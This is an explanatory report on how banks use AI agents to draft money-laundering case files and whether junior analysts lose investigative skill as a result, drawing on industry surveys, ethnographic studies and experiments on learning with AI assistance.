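# Loss of investigator skill when AI agents draft financial crime cases

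## How banks investigate suspected money laundering, and what agents now do

Money laundering is making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income, usually by passing them through accounts and businesses that also have legitimate uses. Most countries require banks to watch for it and to report what they suspect to a financial intelligence unit, the state body that collects these reports for the police and other investigators. Britain's unit is part of the National Crime Agency, and the American one is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Banks use software to scan transactions and tiers of staff to investigate what it flags. Work in the lowest tier has commonly also trained staff for the tiers above.

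Some banks now give much of that lowest tier's work to a drafting agent, an AI system that collects the evidence on a flagged customer, proposes a decision and writes up the case. A junior analyst then reads the draft and approves it. An analyst who only approves drafts may not learn to investigate, and so may be a poor judge of them.

### One alert, from the monitoring system to the report

Suppose a student's current account normally shows a part-time wage coming in and rent going out. Over four days it receives eleven payments totalling £6,400 from nine people with no earlier link to the account, and nearly all of the money goes to a cryptocurrency exchange within hours. The bank's monitoring system compares activity with fixed rules or a model of normal behaviour. It matches these transactions to a known pattern and creates an alert, a notice that the activity is worth checking, though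 nobody suspects the student of anything yet. The alert records the transactions and the pattern they matched.

Most alerts come to nothing. Datos Insights, a research firm, put the industry's false-positive rate at 90 to 95 per cent in 2023, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). The volumes are large all the same: one global bank monitors over a billion transactions a month and filed more than 137,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to a case study in the HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). (The HKMA is the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks.)

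A junior analyst picks up the student's alert. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts*, analysts at this stage gather the customer's identity file, the account history, data on counterparties, devices and logins, and any previous alerts. AnChain.AI, which sells investigation software, estimated in 2025 that gathering this material takes 40 to 60 per cent of investigation time. The analyst then has to work out what the student is doing, perhaps collecting friends' shares of a group holiday, or perhaps acting as a money mule, a person who lets criminals pass money through an account. Payment references, a login from an unfamiliar phone or a recall request from a payer's bank would each make one explanation more likely. The analyst decides whether to close the alert or escalate it, and writes a case narrative recording what the customer did, what the checks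 covered and why the activity does or does not look suspicious. For a closed alert, the narrative may be only a few lines long.

An escalated case goes to a senior investigator. Banks often call the junior's triage Level 1 and this deeper review Level 2. The senior investigator widens the search to linked accounts and earlier cases, decides whether the suspicion is justified, writes a fuller narrative and recommends whether to file a report.

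In a British firm, a named money laundering reporting officer (MLRO) decides whether to report, and the law places that duty on the officer personally. Other countries have similar officers. The MLRO reads the file, may send it back with questions, and records the reasons for the decision, whether or not it is to report. If the MLRO decides to report, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report.

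*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025) describes what FinCEN requires in the American version of the suspicious activity report. The report identifies the subject, gives a date range and a code for the activity, names the institution and a contact, and explains in prose who did what, when, where and how. The bank must file it within 30 calendar days of first detecting the activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a subject, and keep the supporting documents for at least five years. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparation alone take between 25 and 315 minutes, depending on complexity. Naik and colleagues add that narrative quality varies widely with the writer's experience and workload.

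The least experienced staff probably make most of the decisions. If nine in ten alerts are false, first-level investigators close the great majority of them. When a junior investigator wrongly accepts an innocent explanation, such as a holiday, a senior investigator sees the case only if the bank later samples it.

### The same alert with a drafting agent

*Co-Investigator AI* describes one such system in unusual detail. Naik and colleagues first gave raw case data to a single language model. GPT-4 and Claude 3, both long since superseded, handled simple cases but invented transactions and contacts in complicated ones, and checking the drafts took up the time saved by generating them. The team therefore divided the work among specialised agents.

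The student's alert would enter through an ingestion layer, which turns transaction records, account details, customer identifiers and risk signals into structured summaries. A privacy filter then masks names and other sensitive details, because later steps send text to language models run by outside companies. The system restores the details when it assembles the draft.

Next, a crime-type agent scans the summaries for red flags and passes them to conventional machine-learning classifiers. Its output is a ranked list of possible crimes with a confidence score for each; for the student, money mule activity might come first. A planning agent takes that list and starts whichever specialist agents fit. Seven are available:

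- transaction fraud
- the volume and speed of payments
- country risk
- the text of messages and payment notes
- inconsistencies of location
- signs that someone has compromised or misused the account
- patterns in disputed payments

In the student's case, the payment-speed and account-misuse agents would be obvious choices, while the country-risk agent might never run. A separate agent searches news, sanctions lists and regulators' advisories, and an account-linking tool looks for hidden connections between customers.

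A narrative agent receives all these findings and writes the draft, laying out its reasoning in steps. The system attaches confidence scores based on the strength and relevance of the evidence. It also stores current rules, past narratives and earlier findings by type of crime, and uses them in new drafts.

As soon as a draft is ready, a compliance validation agent checks it. This method is called Agent-as-a-Judge because one AI system evaluates the output of others. The agent compares amounts, dates, jurisdictions and identities with the ingested records, compares the risks named in the draft with the specialist agents' findings, and looks for elements the rules require. Mismatches go to a feedback agent, which brings them to a human investigator.

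The investigator's main role is to edit the draft on screen at the end, although the design also lets them steer the planning agent or request another outside search. The feedback agent records the edits and uses them in later drafts. Naik and colleagues say they did not want an "approve-and-go" system and expect people to refine what it produces.

The validation step should be good at finding a wrong amount or a missing date. It is less likely to detect that a line of enquiry is missing, because it checks the draft against the records the system ingested and the findings of the agents that ran. If no agent looked into whether the nine payers know one another, a draft that ignores the question can still pass, so this design relies on the reader to notice the omission.

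Six investigators at a global fintech company, each with several years' experience of such work, rated the drafts. They gave narrative completeness an average of 3.52 out of 5, which the paper reports as 70 per cent. They gave efficiency 3.06, which the paper reports as "61%" time savings, although the figure is a rescaled opinion score and no one timed the work. Neither score measures how often an investigator would miss a mistake in a draft. The six had also learned to write narratives before the system existed, so their ratings are little evidence of what a newcomer would gain from using it.

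Co-Investigator AI writes the narratives for SARs, which come at the end of the process. Commercial products now apply a similar division of labour to first-level alerts. FIS, an American firm that supplies software to banks, sells an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Before assembling evidence, the agent compares the alert with the customer's type, history and expected behaviour. In one of FIS's examples, it does this to distinguish a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits deliberately kept below the reporting threshold. It then gives the analyst a recommendation and a rationale, with each statement linked to its source record. The Paypers reports that no case closes until an analyst confirms it.

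The table shows how each workflow handles an alert like the student's. The agent column combines the Co-Investigator AI design with FIS's requirement for confirmation by an analyst.

| Task | Without an agent | With a drafting agent | What the junior analyst still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather records from the bank's systems | Junior analyst | Ingestion layer | Nothing |
| Spot red flags and name the likely crime | Junior analyst, then senior investigator | Crime-type agent and specialist agents | Reads the result |
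| Choose which lines of enquiry to follow | Junior analyst, then senior investigator | Planning agent | May ask for more |
| Search news and sanctions lists | Junior analyst, then senior investigator | External intelligence agent | May ask for another search |
| Trace linked accounts | Mostly senior investigator | Account-linking tool | Reads the result |
| Write the case narrative | Junior analyst, then senior investigator | Narrative agent | Edits the draft |
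| Check the narrative against the records | The writer, sometimes a colleague | Validation agent, then a person | Checks what the system flags, and anything else that looks wrong |
| Close or escalate | Junior analyst | Agent recommends, junior analyst confirms | Decides, with an answer already on the page |
| Report to the authorities or not | MLRO | MLRO | No part, before or after |

The junior analyst keeps the decision and loses nearly all of the work that used to come before it.

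### How far banks have gone

Adoption figures for "AI in compliance" count pilots together with systems in daily production, and agents that draft for a person's approval together with agents that close alerts themselves. Both distinctions matter for this report.

In the newest supervisory account, the HKMA's June 2026 report, most Hong Kong banks reported actively using AI in risk or compliance, largely to summarise cases, triage alerts, draft narratives and speed up workflows. Only a few described their systems as supporting decisions beyond that, and fewer still run autonomous analytical agents in their core detection work. One regional bank's case study describes its agent for writing investigation reports as a proof of concept. The HKMA expects supervised co-pilots in the near future and rules out autonomous decisions without oversight.

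The most specific figures come from *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), a survey of 125 banks and similar institutions that Chartis Research produced with Hawk, a company that sells AI for this purpose. In case management and investigations, 12 per cent of respondents had AI of any kind in operation or at scale. Another 35 per cent had none, or only individuals using it ad hoc, which leaves 53 per cent piloting or exploring it. Asked about techniques, 21 per cent said they used agentic AI in investigations. If both shares refer to the same 125 institutions, at least 9 per cent of respondents must have been using agentic AI that was not in production.

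Some surveys report higher figures, but most of them cover more than the use of agents in financial crime investigations. Wolters Kluwer's *Q1 2026 banking compliance AI trend report* (2026), a vendor's survey of 148 institutions, found that 31.8 per cent had AI or machine learning of any kind in production and 29.1 per cent were piloting it. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* cites a poll commissioned by SoundHound AI, another vendor, in which 18 per cent of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agentic AI and 33 per cent reported pilots. That poll covered the whole bank, as did a KPMG survey, reported in Cyber Daily's *51% of banks boosting productivity with pilot AI* (2026), which found 51 per cent of banks piloting agents.

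First National Bank of Omaha says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The supplier, Verafin, gives the same 50 per cent figure in its marketing case study, for sanctions alerts and for enhanced due diligence, the closer review that banks give to higher-risk customers. Both companies have an interest in reporting favourable results. Amalgamated Bank, which helped FIS design its agent, is now deploying it. The bank projects that the agent will cut Level 1 review time by more than 90 per cent, Level 2 investigation time by about 98 per cent and the time to prepare a SAR narrative by more than 80 per cent. These forecasts compare the bank's present workflow with what it expects the agent to do.

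Starling, a British digital bank, uses an agent that does more than draft cases. It investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers notes that Starling has not said how far people review those decisions, so it is unclear whether any alerts now close with no human involved. Bernadette Smith, Starling's chief customer and banking officer, expects this work to depend in future on such agents rather than on larger teams of analysts.

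Consultants are also encouraging banks to use agents. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* distinguishes generative AI that helps an investigator, which it claims raises productivity by 15 to 20 per cent, from agents that work on a case from alert to closure. It says these agents need people only for exceptions, oversight and coaching. It also says that one person can supervise 20 or more agents, and that manual work should typically make up less than 15 to 20 per cent of the total. McKinsey bases these figures on its experience with clients.

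Another McKinsey report, summarised in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, is more cautious. It claims that agents cut human processing time by over 40 per cent and wrote more complete reports than analysts did, as scored against a checklist. It also says that people must assess the findings and answer for the decisions, and quotes a Commerzbank executive as saying that "all judgments remain with our team". A checklist can show that a narrative mentions the cryptocurrency exchange, but it is a weak test of whether the student is a money mule.

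Some banks already use agents to draft cases for human approval, and many more are trialling this, but agents rarely, if ever, close cases unsupervised, as far as anyone outside the banks can tell. That could change quickly. Respondents to Chartis's survey expected agents to transform case investigations most, followed by SAR drafting, and 52 per cent expected agents to reduce headcount in financial crime teams within two to three years. Fifty-one per cent ranked "job displacement, erosion of human expertise or creation of over-reliance on automation" as the second-greatest risk of agents. That option combines three fears, so it is unclear how many respondents were worried about lost expertise.

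### What can happen to skill

Erosion of expertise is itself a loose phrase, and the remedies depend on which kind a bank has.

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice. A senior investigator who could once trace the student's money through four accounts might no longer know where to start after three years of reading drafts. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. A junior analyst might approve two thousand drafts without ever having to work out alone whether nine strangers paying into one account are fraud victims or friends splitting the cost of a villa. Mis-skilling means learning a machine's mistakes as if they were good practice. If the drafts treat every transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange as a sign of laundering, the analyst may start to do the same, even in cases he works alone.

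Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, the agent writes in its draft that the payers have no connection with the student, and the analyst approves the draft without opening the payment references, which all mention the same villa.

Experienced investigators can develop automation bias without losing any skill, even in their first week with a new system. This makes the problem harder to diagnose when a bank finds that its reviewers are letting bad drafts through. The reviewers may have stopped looking, or they may never have learned what to look for. Telling them to pay attention might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

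Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in this field depends increasingly on recognising when machine-generated intelligence should not be trusted. If he is right, the job still needs judgment, and it is unclear how newcomers will develop it. A bank could check whether junior analysts who review an agent's drafts still learn to investigate by measuring their unaided performance, which is how well they handle a case with the agent switched off. To check whether their approval still stops bad drafts, it could measure the catch rate, which is the share of materially wrong drafts that reviewers notice. No bank appears to have published either measurement for staff who trained on drafts, so the best available evidence comes from experiments on learning and from accounting, aviation and medicine, where people have worked with automation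 for longer.

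## What investigators learn by working cases themselves

Few researchers have managed to watch bank staff decide that a customer is suspicious. Bosma's doctoral thesis, *Banks as security actors* (2022), draws on three months of observation at a major Dutch bank and describes how an analyst there cleared alerts. For *Policing Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2012), Iafolla interviewed 40 employees at Toronto branches of one large bank and asked what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as a request to wire money overseas. Confidentiality prevented her from watching tellers serve customers. Neither researcher set out to measure skill, but their material suggests that an investigator's judgment has at least five parts: knowing what is normal for a type of customer, noticing what is missing, forming rival explanations, choosing the next check, and deciding when doubt amounts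 to suspicion.

### Five parts of a judgment

In Canada, the legal test for reporting a transaction depends almost entirely on knowing what is normal. Bank employees must report any transaction that they have reasonable grounds to suspect, and Fintrac, the country's financial intelligence unit, ties "reasonable" to normal practice in the employee's industry. Iafolla notes that the law gives staff very little other guidance. An employee who doesn't know how garages bank their takings therefore has nothing to compare a garage's deposits with. Two specialists told Bosma that companies are easier to understand than private customers, because a company usually has a clear reason for the banking product it takes. Bosma gives the example of a firm registered as a consultancy that seems to be selling cement, which a newcomer would probably notice. It is harder to judge whether a real cement merchant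 is taking an unusual share of its income in cash, and an analyst most likely learns this by looking at other merchants.

Absent transactions are hard to notice because an alert contains only those that took place. The analyst whom Bosma observed saw that an account had no fixed expenses, and she recognised from experience that this, along with other oddities, was typical of a particular laundering method.

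She also said she judged a customer's behaviour by asking herself, "would it be logical for me to do it this way?" Her colleagues spoke of a sixth sense, or of looking for a logical story. Launderers supply logical stories too, so an analyst needs at least two possible stories and some idea of how the account would look under each. A car dealer who pays in a lot of cash may simply run a cash-heavy business, or he may be mixing in someone else's money. Bosma mentions that a bank may look at which banknotes a dealer pays in, since it treats €500 notes as a sign of laundering.

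To choose the next check, an investigator has to know where an answer might be. The Dutch analysts read past payments and earlier risk assessments, looked up directors in the trade register and used Google Street View to see whether a business could plausibly operate from its address. Several times, Bosma watched an analyst fail to trace money any further because it had come through another bank, whose records the analyst could not open. The bank could still ask the customer, but a relationship manager who saw no problem could block the question.

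No sum of money determines when doubt becomes suspicion. In the University of Waterloo's *Bank customers’ financial activities being heavily policed*, which announced the findings of Amicelle and Iafolla's *Suspicion-in-the-making* (2018), Iafolla says that the duty to report suspicious transactions is Canada's only reporting duty without a monetary threshold. She adds that the system gives too little weight to people's circumstances. Her earlier study found that the forms tellers fill in have room for a customer's clothes and manner, and for the smell of the banknotes. Amicelle contrasts this face-to-face surveillance with monitoring data at a distance, and an agent mostly has that kind of data.

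Human suspicion is not always reliable. Bosma concludes that the outcome of a review depends heavily on the reviewer's expertise and subjectivity. What feels like a sixth sense could be prejudice, which an analyst can also pick up through experience.

### An importer whose draft looks fine

In an invented example, a company that imports kitchen tiles declared turnover of £15,000 a month when it opened its account. In six weeks it receives £186,000 from nine senders, and it sends 92 per cent of the money abroad within two days of receiving it. The monitoring system raises an alert, and a drafting agent collects the records. In the draft, the agent notes that the customer is a registered importer, describes the senders as trade customers and the foreign recipients as suppliers, and recommends closing the alert because the activity is ordinary trade. Every amount in the draft is correct and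 linked to its source.

Suppose a junior analyst gets the same alert without the draft. She has to write down why the activity does or does not fit the customer, so she needs to know what the bank expected. The company declared turnover of £15,000 a month, which is about £21,000 over six weeks, but it has received nine times that. There may be an innocent reason, such as a declared figure that is years out of date or one very large order. Any importer pays suppliers abroad, but she now has to find out why this one received so much more than expected.

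A tile business that has grown ninefold needs a warehouse and staff. The investigator checks the statement for rent, payroll, freight and customs charges, and finds none. The payments abroad come to £171,120, and the remaining £14,880 is still in the account. If those payments went to suppliers, the company is keeping 8 per cent of its sales to cover every other cost, which seems low. Perhaps it pays its rent and staff from an account at another bank, whose records she cannot see. But the statement shows no transfers to such an account, so some other income would have to be covering those costs.

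She then checks the senders. Nine independent buyers of tiles would probably be builders and shops in different places, but when she looks up their addresses, six of them share one, which belongs to a mail-forwarding service. Small companies often use such services for honest reasons, but she is finding it hard to think of an innocent explanation for the turnover, the missing costs and the shared address together. A company that exists to pass on other people's money would explain all three. Invoices and shipping documents would help her tell which explanation is right, so she escalates the case and says which documents are missing.

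The system requires an analyst only to confirm the agent's draft, so she can approve it without taking any of these steps. The declared turnover may be on a different screen from the £186,000, and nobody makes her divide one by the other. Missing rent is even easier to overlook, because the draft links to payments the company made and has no link for a payment it didn't make. Comparing addresses takes nine look-ups, and the phrase "trade customers" makes them seem unnecessary.

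This comparison slightly overstates how well the analyst would do without a draft. She too could forget the rent or skip the addresses, and might on a busy day. She would find it harder to overlook the turnover, because it is difficult to explain why £186,000 fits a customer without knowing the customer's size. A decent agent should also catch the turnover, as the FIS product described earlier compares each alert with the customer's expected behaviour. In a good system, then, the errors that reach the reviewer are more likely to resemble the missing rent or the shared address. A bank can build checks for these into the agent too, once someone has thought of them.

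A reviewer could also do all three checks herself, but she would then have done most of the investigation, and the bank would have lost much of the time it bought the agent to save.

### Producing an answer and reading one

People usually remember material better if they produce it themselves than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named it in 1978 after experiments with word pairs. Some participants read a pair such as "rapid, fast", while others saw "rapid" and the letter f and had to supply the second word. Those who supplied the word remembered more of the words later. A common explanation is that searching for an answer strengthens the connection between the cue and the answer. By that account, an analyst who works out what a tile importer must spend money on connects importers with rent and freight, rather than with the phrase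 "ordinary trade" that she would have read in the draft.

Remembering a word for an hour is very different from judging companies for a decade, so the effect supports only a modest claim about investigators. Producing a wrong answer also helps little if nobody corrects it.

Recognising a good answer is much easier than finding one, and people easily confuse the two. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, illustrate this with a creativity test that asks for a word connected with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone who hears "sky" can see that it fits. Similarly, weaker chess players can follow a grandmaster's idea once someone leads them through it, although they could not have found it alone. An analyst who reads a sound draft about a shell company may find it obvious and think that she would have seen it too.

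However, beginners often learn more from studying a worked example, a problem with its solution set out step by step, than from trying to solve the problem unaided. In algebra experiments that John Sweller and Graham Cooper published in 1985, students who studied worked solutions and tried a similar problem after each one spent less time learning than students who solved everything themselves, and then solved similar test problems faster. The usual explanation is that beginners without a method use up their limited working memory searching for one, and have little left for noticing the problem's structure. In later experiments, researchers found that the advantage shrinks as learners gain knowledge and can eventually reverse, which they call the expertise reversal effect.

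So a new analyst who has to write up the importer's file from scratch in her first week may learn very little, because she doesn't know to look for rent. A good draft that sets out what the agent checked, and why, might teach her faster than struggling through the file alone. This seems to be the best reason to hope that drafts can train people.

A teacher chooses worked examples that are correct, puts them in a sensible order and follows each with a problem for the student to try. Drafts, however, arrive in whatever order customers trigger alerts, some of them are wrong, and the analyst usually gets another draft after each one instead of a problem to try. If she takes the draft on the importer as a model, she learns to overlook a shell company, which is mis-skilling. Because of the reversal effect, reading that helps her in the first month may hold her back in the second year. Trials of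 people learning with AI assistance test some of this more directly.

### How much the cases can teach

Working cases builds judgment only if the cases contain something to learn. Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Klein studied people such as fire commanders who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition but mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

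Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for such skill. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. Second, the person must be able to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Poker counts as a regular environment despite the role of chance, because good bets pay off over time. Larrick and Feiler give much the same requirements in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Confidence cannot replace either condition, because people cannot tell from how a hunch feels whether it comes from skill.

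Financial crime seems to be moderately regular. Real businesses pay rent, and accounts that launderers control tend to empty quickly. But launderers change their methods, and honest customers change their habits too. Bosma reports that the Covid-19 pandemic changed spending so abruptly that it disrupted banks' monitoring systems. Her interviewees thought terrorist financing was almost impossible to identify because it involves small sums, often from legitimate sources. An investigator may therefore be good at one type of case and bad at another without knowing it. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and say that auditors who are skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much less skilled with signs of fraud. Their only source for the auditor example is a personal communication from another psychologist.

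Feedback is the weaker of the two conditions. American institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires the reports.) The most useful figure on how often banks hear back is much older. It comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks. Participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

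At those rates, a thousand alerts would produce about 40 SARs and one or two inquiries. These figures are rough, because one SAR can cover several alerts and some SARs don't start with an alert. Even from an inquiry, the bank learns only that somebody is interested in the customer, not whether the suspicion was right. The junior analyst who first escalated the alert may never hear about the inquiry.

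Banks have complained about this for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured things such as how many reports led to investigations, but did not consistently pass the results on. A later GAO report explains that a 2021 law required the Justice Department to publish annual statistics on the use of the reports and required FinCEN to give banks more feedback. Yet the ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes the GAO's finding that FinCEN still could not give comprehensive feedback because agencies largely did not collect the data.

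Investigators do use the reports. Nearly 80 per cent of investigations by the criminal arm of the American tax authority had a main subject who was associated with a SAR, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). But that is a share of investigations, not of reports, and the great majority of the millions of reports filed each year could still be of no use to any investigation. FinCEN's own claim of "Effectiveness +90%" is weaker than it sounds, because 90 per cent is the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they valued the data, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that objects to the searches on privacy grounds, points out. An analyst couldn't use any of these figures to find out whether she was right about the tile importer.

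Missing feedback can teach people the wrong lesson as well as leave them ignorant. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for a setting that teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. The hunches came true because he was spreading the disease. First-level work has a milder version of this problem. An analyst hears nothing whether she wrongly closes the importer's alert or correctly closes an innocent one. Since most alerts are innocent, she could be careless for years and feel that she was nearly always right.

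Analysts do get some feedback within the bank. In the Dutch department that Bosma observed, they closed 75 per cent of alerts themselves and had to question the customer about the other 25 per cent, though she warns that these shares may not be typical. A customer's answer can show within days whether an odd payment had an ordinary cause. A second person also checked the reviews, and a senior investigator can send a weak case back. Analysts' judgment therefore probably develops unevenly. They can learn fairly quickly what a normal importer looks like and which checks tend to settle a question. They learn when to treat activity as suspicious mainly from senior colleagues, who have heard little more from the police than the analysts have.

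### Whether first-level work taught much

If the feedback is this poor, junior staff may lose little of value when an agent does the work. Many people who have done the job would say it was mostly copying data between systems and closing false alarms. The estimates given earlier partly support this view, since gathering records takes up about half of investigation time and most alerts are false. Staff at the Dutch bank called the work "clicking away false positives". Dutch banks also put analysts into teams that saw only one kind of customer or alert, and one bank started newcomers on simple alerts such as cash transactions. An analyst could spend a year on cash deposits and never see an importer. Without the copying, analysts might even have more time for difficult cases, if the bank assigns them any.

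The objection is probably right about the copying. An analyst who moves an address from one screen to another doesn't have to come up with an answer, so the generation effect gives no reason to value the task. At most, the analyst reads some transactions along the way.

An investigator learns what normal looks like from false alarms. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as one mark of real expertise, and that ability depends on knowing what is ordinary. The analyst who noticed the missing fixed expenses had presumably seen many accounts that had them. Each time an investigator examines and closes an alert on an innocent importer, she learns a little more about how importers pay for warehouses, when their orders peak and who their customers are. She would not learn this from a training course made up only of proven laundering cases.

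This reply holds only if the analyst actually looked into the alert. An analyst who works out that a spike in deposits came from a trade fair, and writes that down, has produced an explanation. But if she pastes a stock phrase into her sixtieth alert of the day, she learns about as much as she would by approving a draft. How much skill a bank could lose therefore depends on what its first-level job was like before it introduced the agent, which must vary a good deal. Nobody seems to have tested whether analysts with more years of alert work judge unfamiliar files better.

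Investigators may also need less practice than the volume of alerts suggests. Kahneman and Klein say chess mastery takes 10,000 hours, but they add that most skills take less and that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. If a few hundred varied cases, properly worked, are enough to learn what ordinary customers look like, a bank could hand most of its alerts to an agent and still train people on the rest. This is a guess, but the amount of practice needed affects how expensive any remedy would be.

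A more radical objection is that human judgment of this kind isn't worth preserving. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein also say that algorithms should replace loan officers in approving personal loans, because few loans default and people are bad at finding rare cases from weak signals. Money laundering is also rare, and its signals are often weak.

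But unlike a lender, which eventually finds out who failed to repay, a bank seldom finds out who was laundering money. Kahneman and Klein list a reliable, measurable outcome among the conditions for building such an algorithm, along with a low risk that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. Financial crime meets both conditions poorly. An agent that learns from analysts' past decisions also learns any mistakes in them, such as taking a shell company for a tile importer. Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising the algorithms, although they warn that automation bias makes this difficult.

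## Experiments on learning with AI help

Several teams have tested whether people still learn a task when an AI does part of it. In most of these experiments, some participants practise with an AI and some without, and then everyone does a similar task with the AI switched off. The final task measures unaided performance, which can be very different from performance during practice.

Participants in these experiments worked on fractions, school mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, cover letters and customer support, but none investigated financial crime. Some results favour AI help and others count against it. Many are given as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, the average member of the better group outscores about 69 per cent of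 the weaker group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

### Answers on demand

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, loaded with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 per cent and the control group 74 per cent, a standardised difference (d) of 0.45. The AI group also skipped 20 per cent of these problems, compared with 11 per cent for the control group.

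The gap in the first trial is probably overstated. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the second trial, with 667 people, the researchers instead screened participants with a short pretest before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71 per cent for the AI group against 77 for the controls (d = 0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third trial, with 201 people and reading comprehension questions, the figures were 76 per cent against 89 (d = 0.42), and the AI group again skipped more.

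People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group may have just had less practice. Liu and colleagues also suggest that working alone feels like more effort than before once an AI has finished a few problems in seconds. Participants were paid whether or not their answers were correct and could skip problems without penalty, so it is hard to say how much of the drop would remain among people with a reason to try.

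*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, roughly 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. The pupils practised problems on material their course had already covered. One group had only notes and textbooks. A second had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

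The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. This is a percentage of the control group's grades, so it isn't comparable with the d values above. The harm largely disappeared among pupils who had used GPT Tutor, but Bastani and colleagues don't claim that the tool improved their later scores.

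A bank that judges trainees by the quality of the narratives they approve is doing the equivalent of judging pupils by their practice scores. Pupils who used GPT Base had much better practice scores even though they were learning less.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) used a setting closer to professional work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several jobs at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. All could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

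The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also describe the gap as 17 per cent, but they report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 per cent. The effect is fairly large either way (d = 0.74), and the AI group was not significantly faster. The sample is small, but a pilot with 20 people found a bigger gap in the same direction.

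The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors in code. During the tasks, programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors and had to work out what each one meant, while those with AI had run into a median of one. Debugging is the skill measured in these experiments that is closest to noticing what is wrong with a draft. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, and it rests on a handful of questions.

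Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the research, says participants knew a quiz was coming but were encouraged to work as quickly as possible. An analyst with a queue of alerts is in much the same position. Anthropic also makes the Claude models that run the FIS agent described earlier, so the result was inconvenient for the company.

### How people used the help

The group averages don't show how much individual programmers differed. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of AI use.

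| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the second task to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to check or repair the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
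| Took the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

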